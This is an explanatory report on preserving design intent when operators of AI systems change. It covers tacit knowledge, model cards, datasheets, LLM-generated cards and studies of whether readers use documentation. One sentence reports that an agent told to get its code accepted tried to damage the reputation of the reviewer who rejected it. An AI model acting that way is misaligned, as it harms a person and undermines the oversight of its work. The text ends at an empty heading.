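# Handover practices for preserving design intent when the operators of AI systems change

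## What has to survive a change of operators?

Organisations often keep using an AI system after the people who built it or first ran it have left. Their successors have to find out what the system is for, why its settings were chosen, and how it goes wrong. Handover practices are the documents, briefings and rules meant to pass that information on. Researchers devised a few for AI, such as the model card, a short document on a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits. Most of the practices are older. Software teams write runbooks, which explain how to operate a system and deal with particular faults, and hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants have long had rules for passing responsibility from one crew or shift to the next.

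### Operators and how they change

The operator of an AI system is the person or team responsible for running it after deployment, who can change or stop it. For a fraud model, the operator is the team that can retune it or switch it off, while a clerk who reads its scores is a user. Companies sometimes divide the operator's job. Christian Petersen, chief technology officer of Neuralogics Group, argued in IT Brew's *Who really controls AI in an organization?* that every AI system needs a business owner and a technical owner, and that companies should write down why they have the system. Petersen speaks as a vendor, so this is advice rather than evidence. When the job is divided this way, a company may lose knowledge of the system's purpose if the business owner leaves. If the technical owner leaves, it may lose the reasons behind the settings even though everyone still agrees on the purpose.

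Operator turnover is any replacement of the people who hold this responsibility. It happens when someone resigns or retires, a reorganisation moves the system to another department, the company outsources the system's operation to a contractor, or a buyer acquires the whole business. Handover is the transfer of the responsibility together with the information needed to carry it out. Sometimes nobody takes over, and an AI agent keeps running without an owner.

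How much a successor can recover depends less on the formal reason for a departure than on whether anyone can still answer questions. Robillard, in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, interviewed 27 developers and managers at three software companies and collected 41 situations in which a team had lost knowledge through departures. He sorted them by whether the departure was sudden or anticipated, permanent or temporary, and complete (the person no longer shares what they know) or partial. One retiree left his contact details and offered to write up what his successors would need. A developer who had only moved to another team could not remember the feature he had built ten years earlier, so his departure was effectively complete. Two weeks' notice felt sudden to colleagues when the person leaving had just finished something new. At one company nobody left, but a client cut the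 work from four full-time developers to a few hours a month, and the team forgot things it had never written down. Interviews at three companies cannot show how common these situations are, and Robillard does not claim that they do.

Handover is also harder when an organisation buys or outsources its AI system, because the information may belong to somebody else. *We're Not Done Yet*, guidance from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, warns government agencies that a vendor keeps its training and validation processes private unless the contract says otherwise. An agency that later changes vendor may find that it never had the information it needs to hand over.

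The damage from a handover may not show right away. *That Developer Left the Project!* (Verdecchia, Sarri and Vicario, 2026) describes poorly documented software components that only one or two people understand. Such a component causes trouble only once its author has stopped supporting it and somebody needs to change it. The evidence so far comes from one open-source project and interviews with two of its developers, but the idea fits AI systems well because a new operator can run an inherited system for months before changing a setting that matters.

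### Design intent and instructions for use

At that moment, the successor needs the design intent, which has four parts: the system's goal, the limits within which it should achieve that goal, the assumptions on which the design depends, and the reasons for the designers' choices. Safety engineers define intent in much the same way. Nancy Leveson's textbook chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* describes a format called an intent specification. Its level on system purpose contains goals, constraints, assumptions about the environment and known limitations, and every level records what engineers decided and why.

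In an invented example, an insurer runs four AI agents, programs that carry out steps of a job on their own. The first takes in claims, the second checks them for fraud, the third sets the payout and the fourth pays it. The insurer has tuned them to close as many claims a day as possible, though its real goal is to pay valid claims promptly. The first operators capped automatic payments at 200 an hour because they had noticed that the fraud check misses more fraud when it is rushed. That weakness is a known failure mode, a way of going wrong that someone has already observed or predicted. A new operator then takes over and can see the target on the dashboard and the cap in the settings, but finds no reason for the cap and takes it for a leftover from a more cautious time. The new operator lifts the cap, and the insurer closes more claims but also pays more fraudulent ones.

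Nobody in this story disobeyed an instruction. An operator could correctly follow "No more than 200 automatic payments an hour" without knowing anything about the fraud check. But deciding whether to change the cap requires knowing the reason for it (rushed checks miss fraud) and the assumption behind the number (at 200 an hour, this fraud check, on this mix of claims, misses few enough). An operator who knew both could see that a faster fraud check might justify a higher cap, and that a run of more complicated claims might call for a lower one. Leveson's chapter makes the general point that accidents frequently happen because a change to the system or its surroundings violates the assumptions of the original hazard analysis and makes a safe design unsafe.

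When the reason for a requirement is lost, people may also keep following it after it is no longer needed. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the refurbishment of the B61 nuclear bomb. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge, tested the bomb against the military's original requirements from the 1960s. One of them covered conditions that the military no longer used. A review due in 2001 and 2002 should have caught this. Two more years passed before the military told the agency that the requirement was unnecessary, and another two before anyone changed it. Meanwhile the agency's engineers, following the specification, had been trying to develop a new material for the bomb, which added $11 million to the cost.

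### Written and tacit knowledge

Writing the reasons down would have saved the insurer, but it is not always enough, because people who run a system also have tacit knowledge, which they have never put into words and may be unable to. In *The TEA Set*, the classic study of tacit knowledge, Collins (1974) examined how the ability to build a new type of laser spread between laboratories. He recalled in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, that the journals carried good information on how to build one, yet everyone who worked from the articles alone failed. Their lasers looked right but did not work. The lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, and a circuit diagram does not show the length of a wire. Builders who worked from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long.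 Anyone who had visited a working laboratory copied the odd metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

Collins later explained the short lead in a few sentences, so it could have been written down. It stayed out of the articles because readers did not know that it mattered and so could not ask. Much of the knowledge that leaves with an operator is probably of this kind, and a good interviewer could get it on paper. Some of it is skill, which comes only with practice. One manager in Robillard's study said that people leave a handover session thinking they have understood everything, until a customer arrives with a real fault. Another went back to his own notes on a procedure he had never had to run alone, and had to work out what he had meant.

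The most expensive case is disputed. GAO found that the NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material used in the W76 warhead, because it had kept few records in the 1980s and almost all the expert staff had retired or left. Later work at a pilot plant showed that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, which suggests that the former staff knew more than the records contained. The programme ran a year late and $69 million over budget. GAO attributed this to poor management of the known risk, including the late opening of a new factory, as well as to the lost knowledge. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA denied having lost the knowledge but acknowledged that retirements had complicated rebuilding production.

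### Why AI makes it harder

When the expert had gone and the documents were no help, the developers Robillard studied read the code as a last resort, ran it under a debugger and worked out what it did. This was slow and recovered only part of the design intent. They could establish how the software behaved without learning whether anyone had intended that behaviour, so they could not tell whether a customer's complaint described a fault or a feature.

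A trained model gives the successor far less to read. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a very large number of numerical values until the outputs score well, rather than from rules that developers wrote line by line. MITRE describes many such models as complex, not fully explainable and liable to respond unexpectedly to unexpected inputs. Their performance also drifts as the data, the environment or people's behaviour changes, so a description that was accurate at the handover can become wrong even if nobody edits the system. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues) lists exploratory development among the features that make machine-learning projects harder to collaborate on. If a team chose a setting by trying many and keeping the best, the score may be the only reason it can record.

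Ordinary software is moving in the same direction now that AI writes so much of it. Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) builds on the computer scientist Peter Naur's view that the theory of a program lives in the minds of its builders. It separates two kinds of loss. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding, and intent debt is the absence of recorded goals, constraints and rationale. Storey describes a student team that got stuck in week eight of a course because simple changes broke things in unexpected places. Nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions, even though they had built the product themselves. This is one anecdote in support of a proposal, and Storey does not measure how often it happens. Her second paper, *Cognitive Tours* (2026), says cognitive debt is present when no one can confidently explain how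 a system works or predict the effect of a change. This is a useful test, and the insurer's new operator would have failed it on the cap.

Knowledge of the gap between what a system optimises and what its owners want also has to survive. Training and tuning need a measurable target, so somebody has to turn the goal into one. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) presents this as a design step, in which the designer lists the principal's objectives, defines each precisely, and later asks whether the design's assumptions are correct. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes among the ways of losing control an AI built to optimise only some of the intended goals, and one that ranks them differently from what its designers intended. At the insurer, the target "close claims" covered promptness but not validity. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports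 that an agent instructed to get its code accepted tried to damage the reputation of the reviewer who had rejected it.

Good metrics can hide a gap between a system's target and its goal for a long time. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) gives the example of a public agency that uses a scoring system under a written policy of human oversight. Accuracy improves, but officers override the score less and less, because deferring to it is faster and supervisors come to treat deference as standard practice. The agency then moves staff from deliberation to throughput. No metric gets worse and no one breaks a rule, so a new operator who judged the system by its figures at this point would conclude that it was doing what it was built to do. A person has to pass on the goal when operators change, because the configuration and dashboard preserve only the target.

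Systems of several agents are harder still to hand over, because agents that adapt to one another can behave in ways that no single component explains. Suppose the insurer's four agents all keep adjusting to the daily target. The intake agent gradually starts writing tidier summaries that the fraud check clears quickly, and the fraud check then clears more of them. An engineer who tested either agent alone might find nothing wrong. Separate handover documents for the four agents would also miss the problem, unless someone had described how the agents affect each other. The evidence for this concern comes mostly from older engineering. Leveson's chapter places the hardest problems of complex systems at the interfaces between components. Its example is highly automated aircraft, where investigators blamed pilots for accidents that owed more to how designers had fitted aircraft, avionics and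 cockpit displays together. Aircraft components do not retrain themselves, so if anything the comparison understates the difficulty. MITRE adds that as AI systems and their interactions with people multiply, the number of tests needed to find the consequences becomes unmanageable.

### Five conditions

Information about a system helps a later operator only if five conditions hold:

1. Recorded: someone put it into a form that outlasts their own memory and employment.
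2. Kept current: someone revised it when the system, its use or its surroundings changed.
3. Delivered: it reached the new operator, who could find it at the moment of need.
4. Understood: the new operator grasped what it meant for this system.
5. Acted on: it changed what the new operator did, or stopped a change that would have done harm.

All five conditions have to hold at once. If, hypothetically, each held nine times in ten and independently of the rest, the information would serve its purpose only about six times in ten (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A study showing that people write more documents, or open them more often, has therefore tested only one of the conditions. Personal contact can make the first condition unnecessary, as it did for the laser builders, but only while the knowledgeable person is still available, and the problem returns at the next change of operators.

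Robillard's interviews include nearly every kind of failure. One company deleted a departing employee's files along with the recordings of his explanations. Elsewhere, a document lacked the latest enhancements. Some teams could not find an expert's documentation without the expert's help, and one developer described colleagues giving up on an hour-long video that might have answered a specific question. Information also fails to reach the people who need it in safety-critical work. Boeing did not mention the faulty 737 MAX software in the pilot manual, and MITRE counts this omission among several causes of the crashes.

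Understanding is harder to observe, and organisations tend to infer it from delivery. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) reject that inference in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, and their survey of existing products suggests it is widespread. They found three commercial systems in which a software agent passes a customer's conversation to a human with its history or a summary, and none of them establishes that the human has understood it. Skipping this step can cause serious harm. MITRE cites the British government's use of voice recognition to detect cheating in English tests for immigrants. Officials did not understand how often the software was wrong, undertrained staff checked the recordings it flagged, and the government cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error.

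Even a lesson that someone has written down and circulated may change nothing. In its own report on an earlier warhead programme, the NNSA warned against assuming that it could repeat what it had done before. GAO found that the agency considered a substitute for Fogbank in 2000 but dropped it, partly because it had made Fogbank before. It did not return to the idea until March 2007, when it could not produce a usable batch. Leveson recommends putting safety information where people make the decision, since engineers are unlikely to read volumes of hazard analysis and connect it to the part they are working on. For the insurer, that would mean putting a sentence about rushed fraud checks beside the field where an operator enters the cap.

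## What do model cards and datasheets record about purpose and failures?

An operator who inherits an AI system may have some documentation even if nobody prepared a handover. Developers who publish a model usually publish a model card with it, and some publish a datasheet, which describes a dataset's origins, contents and suitable uses. Both formats have room to record the purpose of a model or dataset and some of its weaknesses. They have much less room for the reasons behind a running system's settings, and the insurer's new operator lacked those reasons.

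### From component datasheets to system cards

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. An engineer can judge whether a capacitor suits a circuit without speaking to its manufacturer. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for data used to train and test models. Their datasheet is a list of questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They advised dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data and to answer each group at the stage it concerns, so that creators record their choices at about the time they make them.

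In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page document to accompany a trained model. Their main worry was uneven performance. Researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and buyers could not have learned this from the systems' documentation. A model card would therefore give separate test results for different groups of people and conditions. Mitchell and colleagues listed the readers they expected, from developers comparing models to policymakers and people affected by a model's output. The list does not include a team taking over a running system, which rarely needs help choosing a model because its predecessors have already chosen one.

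A system card is a developer's longer report on a model or product, including safety tests. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes system cards as the stage after model cards and cites reports from OpenAI and Google as examples. System cards have no common list of fields like the one Mitchell and colleagues drew up, though academics have proposed some. *AI Data Development* (2025) sets out a scorecard for one such framework, which gives a dataset's documentation one point for a clearly stated purpose, zero for a vague one and minus one for none. A system card covers only what the developer released. If the insurer rents a model from a large AI company, that company's system card may warn about the model's weaknesses, but it won't cover the insurer's payment cap because its writers don't know about it.

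### Fields for goals, limits, reasons and failures

The table below sets the parts of design intent, and known failure modes, against the fields of the two standard formats.

| What a successor needs | Datasheet | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Motivation: the purpose, the task in mind, the gap to fill | Intended use: main uses and users, and why the developers created the model |
| Limits | Uses: recommended and non-recommended uses | Out-of-scope uses |
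| Assumptions | No field of their own; answers on sampling reveal some | No field of their own; the factors section reveals some |
| Reasons for choices | Some, about sampling and data splits | Some, about test data and metrics |
| Trade-offs and rejected alternatives | No field | No field |
| Known failure modes | Composition: errors, noise and redundancies | Spread over factors, test results, ethical considerations and caveats |

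Model cards and datasheets both record purpose well. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) defines the uses part of a datasheet as the creators' design intentions. Datasheets also include questions about future use, one of which is whether the dataset's composition or processing affects later uses, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025).

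Model cards also have a field for limits, but developers can fill it in without giving a reason. Mitchell and colleagues based the out-of-scope uses field on warning labels for food and toys, and one of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (tokens are the word fragments a language model processes). Like the insurer's cap, the 100-token limit is given without a reason, so it will not help an operator decide whether a retrained version could handle shorter texts.

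The reasons that datasheets and model cards ask for concern data and tests. A datasheet's author should explain why a sample is unrepresentative, why information is missing, and why the creators recommend a particular split of the data for training and testing. A model card's author should explain why the performance measures were chosen. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that model cards disclose developers' assumptions, but their outline has no heading for assumptions, so an author has to think of including them.

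A short form could include prompts for more information about purpose. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, a 2020 paper on borrowing practices from software engineering, includes a template for specifying a dataset before anyone builds it. Whoever fills it in must state what people should not use the data for "and why", whose needs they consulted, and how they resolved conflicts between those needs. The template also has lines for an owner and the date of the last update.

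Known failures can appear in several sections of a model card. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the ethical considerations section as covering foreseen risks and their mitigation, and the caveats section as covering concerns that fit nowhere else. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists "risks and harms" and "mitigations" among the subdivisions of ethical considerations. A weakness that depends on lighting or on the user's age belongs under factors. Mitchell and colleagues wanted every card to have a version number partly so that readers could match known bugs to the right version, but they provided no field for the bugs. A successor looking for known failures therefore has to read the whole card, although cards are short.

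### How developers fill the fields in

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, as they stood on 11 January 2026. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numerical values that training produced. Of the 500, 498 (99.6%) had a model card and 376 (75.2%) had what the study calls safety-specific fields. Only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy, the developer's statement of what people may not do with the model.

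The 75.2% figure needs to be read carefully because it seems to rest on a keyword search. Chae and colleagues took twelve categories of risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, listed keywords for each, and counted a category as present if a card contained at least one of them. Some of the keywords are very ordinary words. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes anything beginning with "capabilit", and the list for information security includes "capabilities". A card that advertised a model's "strong reasoning capabilities" would count towards both categories, which were the two most common, at 256 and 288 models. "Environment" would match instructions for setting up a programming environment. The method can also miss real warnings, such as "This model misses more fraud when it is rushed", which contains none of the keywords.

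The keyword counts cannot show how many cards describe a real weakness or whether those descriptions are accurate. Chae and colleagues also read the cards and report, without giving a number, that safety sections frequently consist of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content. These disclaimers omit the tests behind the warning, the failures anyone observed and the conditions that caused them. A new operator learns almost nothing from such a disclaimer, since it applies to nearly every language model.

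The 21.2% understates how many developers have set limits on use. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Including Qwen would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving it out makes sense for a study of cards, but it also shows that a person who has only the card will not learn that Alibaba's limits exist.

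In Chae and colleagues' sample of 500 models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance keywords on a model's card. The developer's identity mattered a good deal, with Meta's and Google's cards containing more of the keywords and Qwen's fewer. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the bottom 80% and found that the popular ones had longer cards, more code examples and more links. The two results are compatible because every model in the smaller study was already very popular, and because Chae and colleagues counted governance keywords while Wu and colleagues measured length and layout. A card can have many code examples to help people start using a model without any description of how the model fails.

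*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) drew up 43 requirements for documentation, mostly from guidelines on AI ethics, and checked ten model cards against them. The model card format covers 20 of the 43. Five cards that earlier researchers had praised together covered 13, and five cards of models trending in early 2025 together covered 11. Many of the requirements, such as reporting energy use, would not help a new operator. But almost all the cards gave intended uses, fewer discussed limitations, and none explained a trade-off between competing design goals. Ten cards are too few to estimate how often model cards omit trade-offs, but poor selection does not explain the omission, because half the cards were chosen for their good reputation.

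Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) give field-by-field figures for 48 human-written cards in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. They sorted the cards' contents under Mitchell and colleagues' headings to test software. They started from the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face and kept only English cards of at least 1,000 words for original models, with one card per organisation. Only 231 of the 926 English cards were that long, so the empty fields described below come from some of the fullest cards available.

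| Field | Cards with nothing to put in it (of 48) |
|---|---|
| Primary intended uses | 0 |
| Caveats | 3 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 |
| Training data: motivation | 17 |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 |
| Evaluation data: motivation | 29 |
| Decision thresholds | 45 |

Every developer in this group recorded what the model was for, and nearly all recorded some caveat, but more than half gave no reason for their choice of test data. A decision threshold is the score at which a model's output triggers an action, such as flagging a claim. Models that generate text or images often have no threshold, so the 45 blanks in that field are not necessarily omissions.

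People have long complained that model cards are incomplete. In 2024 Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 cards. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the cards varied widely in quality, and their sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. The analysis predates many models now in use, so it is better evidence of past practice than of current practice.

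### When the model changes or becomes part of a product

Even a full and accurate card describes only one version of one model, and operators often run a modified one. They may fine-tune a model (continue its training on their own examples), merge it with another by combining the two models' numerical values, or quantise it, storing the values less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The new model needs a card, and the easiest way to produce one is to start from the original model's card. Toma and colleagues excluded such derivative models from their sample because the cards often extend the original's. One of their examples is a quantised version of Meta's Llama 2, whose card combines text about the original with text about the new version.

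An inherited card can mislead because the tests in it were run on a different model. Chae and colleagues warn that safety properties do not automatically carry over, and that a little further training can weaken a model's safeguards. They want anyone who releases a fine-tuned model to update or replace the card and repeat the main safety tests, even after a change that looks minor. They also note that developers often train a model on text that another model generated, or use another model to grade its answers, and rarely disclose this in a standard way. The new model may then pick up habits or weaknesses from a model that its documentation never mentions. An operator who found such a weakness would have no reason to look for its cause in that other model.

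Chae and colleagues offer a "safety card" template that would address several of these problems. It has a field for known failure modes with an instruction to be specific, a list of everything the developer did not test, a set of deployment assumptions to tick, and a date for the next review. These prompts suit a successor better than those in the original model card. Nobody has shown that they work, and Chae and colleagues call for controlled experiments on what developers do with such documents.

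The gap is wider when a company builds the model into a product. Gebru and colleagues noted that in electronics, a seemingly insignificant variation in one component can have serious consequences for the whole system. A card for the insurer's fraud model could correctly report its accuracy on test claims but omit how fast claims arrive, who reviews the flagged ones, and whether the intake agent has started to write summaries that make every claim look tidy. The model's developer could not have known any of this, so the organisation that runs the deployment has to record it.

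IBM's FactSheets document the whole AI system in which a model is embedded. Puhlfürß and colleagues compared three documentation frameworks, including FactSheets and the model card, and found that only FactSheets had a place for trade-offs between competing goals and for the mechanisms that keep a system accurate after release. However, Hugging Face adopted the model card, and that is the format most developers know.

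### A card for the claims system

Suppose the insurer's first operators took care to write a model card for the fraud check, using Mitchell and colleagues' nine headings. Both the insurer and the card's entries are invented.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Fraud classifier, version 3; the claims team fine-tuned it from an open-weight model |
| Intended use | Flag suspicious home and motor claims for staff to review before payment. Out of scope: commercial claims |
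| Factors | Type of claim; length of the file; claims checked per hour |
| Metrics | Share of fraudulent claims flagged. Decision threshold: flag at a score of 0.7 or more |
| Evaluation data | 5,000 past claims that investigators had already settled |
| Training data | Home and motor claims from the previous three years |
| Quantitative analyses | Detection by type of claim and by hourly volume |
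| Ethical considerations | A false flag delays payment to an honest customer |
| Caveats and recommendations | Misses more fraud when rushed |

This card is better than most of those in the studies above. It gives the fraud model's purpose, which is to flag suspicious claims, and describes the known failure mode in plain words under a sensible heading. But a card for one model has no field for the purpose of the whole system, which is to pay valid claims promptly.

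The card also omits the cap of 200 payments an hour, because the cap is a setting of the payment agent and the card describes the fraud model. The nearest heading, decision thresholds, covers only the score at which the fraud model flags a claim. A new operator who read the card would learn that rushing the fraud check is dangerous, but would still have to connect that warning with the cap in the payment agent's settings.

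A careful author could explain the cap under caveats, where any content is allowed. But the format has no prompt for such an explanation, so the author would have to remember to include it, and the successor would have to open the fraud model's card before changing the payment agent. A datasheet for the training claims might preserve one part of the reasoning. Its question about whether the sample is representative could lead the author to mention that the data contained few complicated claims. A later operator would then have reason to doubt the figure of 200 if the mix of claims changed.

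### Cards written by software

Writing model cards takes time that developers would rather spend elsewhere, so researchers have tried to automate the work with large language models. Toma and colleagues built two tools. MCTidy moves the contents of an existing card under the standard headings. MCGenie writes a new card from the files in a model's repository, such as configuration files, and the research paper if there is one. It is instructed to use only those files, cite a source for every piece of information, and write "Insufficient information" where the files do not cover a field.

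To test MCGenie, Toma and colleagues removed the human-written cards of their 48 models and had the tool write replacements. Every section was correct in 26 of the new cards (54%), and the other 22 each had one to three faulty sections out of 34. In about 60% of the errors, the card did not match the source it cited, for instance on the size of a dataset. About 23% were unsupported inferences by the tool. Some mismatches came from inconsistencies in the repository. For one speech-recognition model, the paper and the configuration file gave different figures for the same input property.

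These figures are weak evidence because a jury of language models judged correctness, and one of the two main jurors, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written the cards. The jurors were given only the files that a card cited, and the researchers did not check the verdicts by hand because that required specialist knowledge of dozens of models. A section that reads "Insufficient information" also carries little risk of error, so a card can be fully correct and still leave out much of what a successor needs. Toma and colleagues also report an average similarity of 0.9 between generated and human-written cards, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Sections that were empty in both versions had some of the highest scores, while motivations, caveats and recommendations had some of the lowest.

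Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on a larger scale. They assembled 2,541 sets of documents, each linking a paper, its code and its Hugging Face page. Language models drafted reference cards from all three sources, and another model edited the drafts. The team then asked a range of models to write cards from the paper alone, and found that models which filled in more of the card tended to be less faithful to the source. When the drafting models agreed closely about a model's ethical considerations, it was usually because the documents contained hardly anything about them. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that a card is right.

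For a handover, the errors about reasons matter most. MCTidy was only supposed to move text around, but it added unsupported material to the field for the training data's motivation in 8 of the 48 cards, and to the field for the evaluation data's motivation in 7. This material was apparently based on features such as the model's size. MCTidy also dropped some genuine explanations, including a sentence stating why one model's developers ran an evaluation. Toma and colleagues regard most of the inventions as vague and easy to correct. That may be true for the people who built the model, but a successor cannot tell a plausible invented reason from a real one and could act on it.

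MCGenie's results also show that the real reasons come from research papers, which 26 of the repositories included. When Toma and colleagues removed the papers and ran the tool again, its output gave no motivation for the training data in any of the 26. It could still describe what kind of model each one was, because the configuration files contain that. Most organisations that fine-tune a model for their own use never publish a paper about it.

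Gebru and colleagues objected to automation from the start, writing that creating a datasheet "is not intended to be automated", because the questions should make creators reflect on what they are doing and perhaps change it. Even an accurate card lacks this benefit if nobody had to think about it. The argument for automation is that many developers write a poor card or none at all, and that software can recover facts they left out. MCGenie entered something under decision thresholds for 15 of the 48 models, whereas the human authors had done so for three. An organisation could also run such a tool after every change to a system to help keep the factual parts of its documents current.

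Better language models will probably make fewer mistakes in copying figures from a file, but they cannot recover a reason that nobody recorded. Given the insurer's files, a generator would find the number 200 in the payment agent's settings and could cite it correctly. It could give the reason only if one of the first operators had left it in a code comment, message or ticket that the generator could read. Otherwise, the best it can do is mark the reason as missing, which helps the insurer only if someone notices the gap and asks the first operators while they can still be reached.

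## Do the people who receive documentation read and use it?

Even if the insurer's first operators had written down the reason for the cap and the file had reached their successor, the successor would still have to open it, understand it and remember it when changing the payment agent's settings. Proposals for documenting AI outnumber studies of what happens to the documents. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed frameworks and 22 empirical studies in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*.

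Much of the empirical work concerns the people who write documentation. Heger and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding ML Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, had 14 practitioners at one large technology company answer the 51 questions of a datasheet about a dataset they had worked with, and then interviewed them. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners about the difficulties of putting documentation into practice. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* describes an attempt to nudge data scientists towards better model cards while they develop a model. Heger and colleagues had good reason to start with writers, since a document can only be as useful as its contents. They also learned something about readers by accident, because about a third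 of their participants misunderstood or ignored the instructions for the form's comment boxes.

A study of readers can measure opinion, comprehension or behaviour. The insurer's new operator might say that the handover file is clear, which is an opinion, or predict that more fraud will get through if the cap is removed, which shows comprehension. The insurer needs the right behaviour, which is to leave the cap alone until someone has tested the fraud check at a higher speed.

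People's opinions about what helps them can be a poor guide to what changes their behaviour. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. For some patients they had no help, and for others they saw the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggestion, or an AI's suggestion with a simple explanation. The AI's suggestions changed what they prescribed, but adding the explanation had no further effect. Doctors' reports of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions. The experiment tested explanations of single recommendations, so it is only indirect evidence about model cards, but it is a reason to be careful with surveys in which people say that a document would help them.

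### Engineers with and without a datasheet

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) provides the best evidence that documentation changes behaviour. Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a project with data they had never seen. Each received 171 photographs of faces and a brief from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted software to detect faces in its shops and later recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. The engineers worked on their own computers for about 25 minutes, thinking aloud while Boyd recorded their screens.

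Boyd had planted several ethical problems. About 71% of the photographs showed people who appeared to be men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white, so a model trained on them might well perform worse on everyone else. The datasheet disclosed this imbalance. It also mentioned that the people photographed had not necessarily consented, without calling this an ethical problem. It did not cover the dangers of the shops' plan, such as punishing people for behaviour that merely looks suspicious.

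The engineers who had the datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without it, and they relied on it heavily to work out what a problem involved. Boyd assigned the datasheets at random, so the difference can reasonably be attributed to them. However, she mostly measured whether engineers noticed problems, and an engineer who remarks on an imbalance may still train a model on the data. The sample was also small and included eight students. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. Boyd also filled in the datasheet herself, knowing which problems she had planted, whereas an ordinary author has to guess what will matter.

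She also asked the engineers what had made them notice a problem. They struggled to answer, even when she reworded the question, and talked in general terms about how they had heard of such issues. Interviews alone would therefore have shown little about whether the datasheet had helped.

### Short cards and fuller information

Boyd compared having a document with having none, whereas *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a short document with a long one. Each of the 235 participants wrote two emails supporting or opposing two hypothetical supermarket systems, one that identified customers by their faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. Participants used a full impact assessment report for one email and, for the other, a card that presented the same kinds of information more briefly. Two of the researchers scored the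 emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Readers | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| 105 members of the US public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

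The times include both reading and writing. All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. The developers gained more from it than the public did, although fewer of them preferred it, which is another case where opinion did not match performance.

A high score meant that the email made a clear recommendation and backed it with varied arguments specific to that system. The score is closer to a measure of comprehension than of opinion, but there was no correct answer, so a well-argued email could still recommend the wrong thing. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. The author of a short document may also cut a sentence that a successor later needs. For example, "misses more fraud when rushed" may look like a minor detail, but it matters if someone wants to raise the cap.

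A larger experiment found no benefit from extra information. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 420 US doctors about an imaginary patient and a fictional AI tool called MedAssist. The survey randomly gave each doctor more or less information about the tool. The amount made no significant difference to the doctors' confidence, their ratings of the tool's effectiveness, or whether they said they would prescribe a drug or refer the patient. Doctors with some prior experience of AI gave MedAssist more credit for improving their decisions, whichever version they read.

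This survey asked about hypothetical decisions, and only about 4% of the doctors sampled took part. A more important limitation for handovers is that Kim and colleagues tested only whether more information raised ratings of confidence and effectiveness. Good documentation of a weakness should sometimes lower a reader's confidence, but this test could not have counted a fall as a significant effect.

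Research on labels for patients also often treats trust as the goal. *From assistance to autonomy* reports work presented at a US Food and Drug Administration meeting in January 2026. Information about regulatory approval, performance, clinician oversight and the benefits of AI raised patients' trust in AI-enabled heart devices by 14% to 19%. Higher trust may help a manufacturer, but an operator who inherits a system needs to know when to distrust it.

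### What clinicians say about labels

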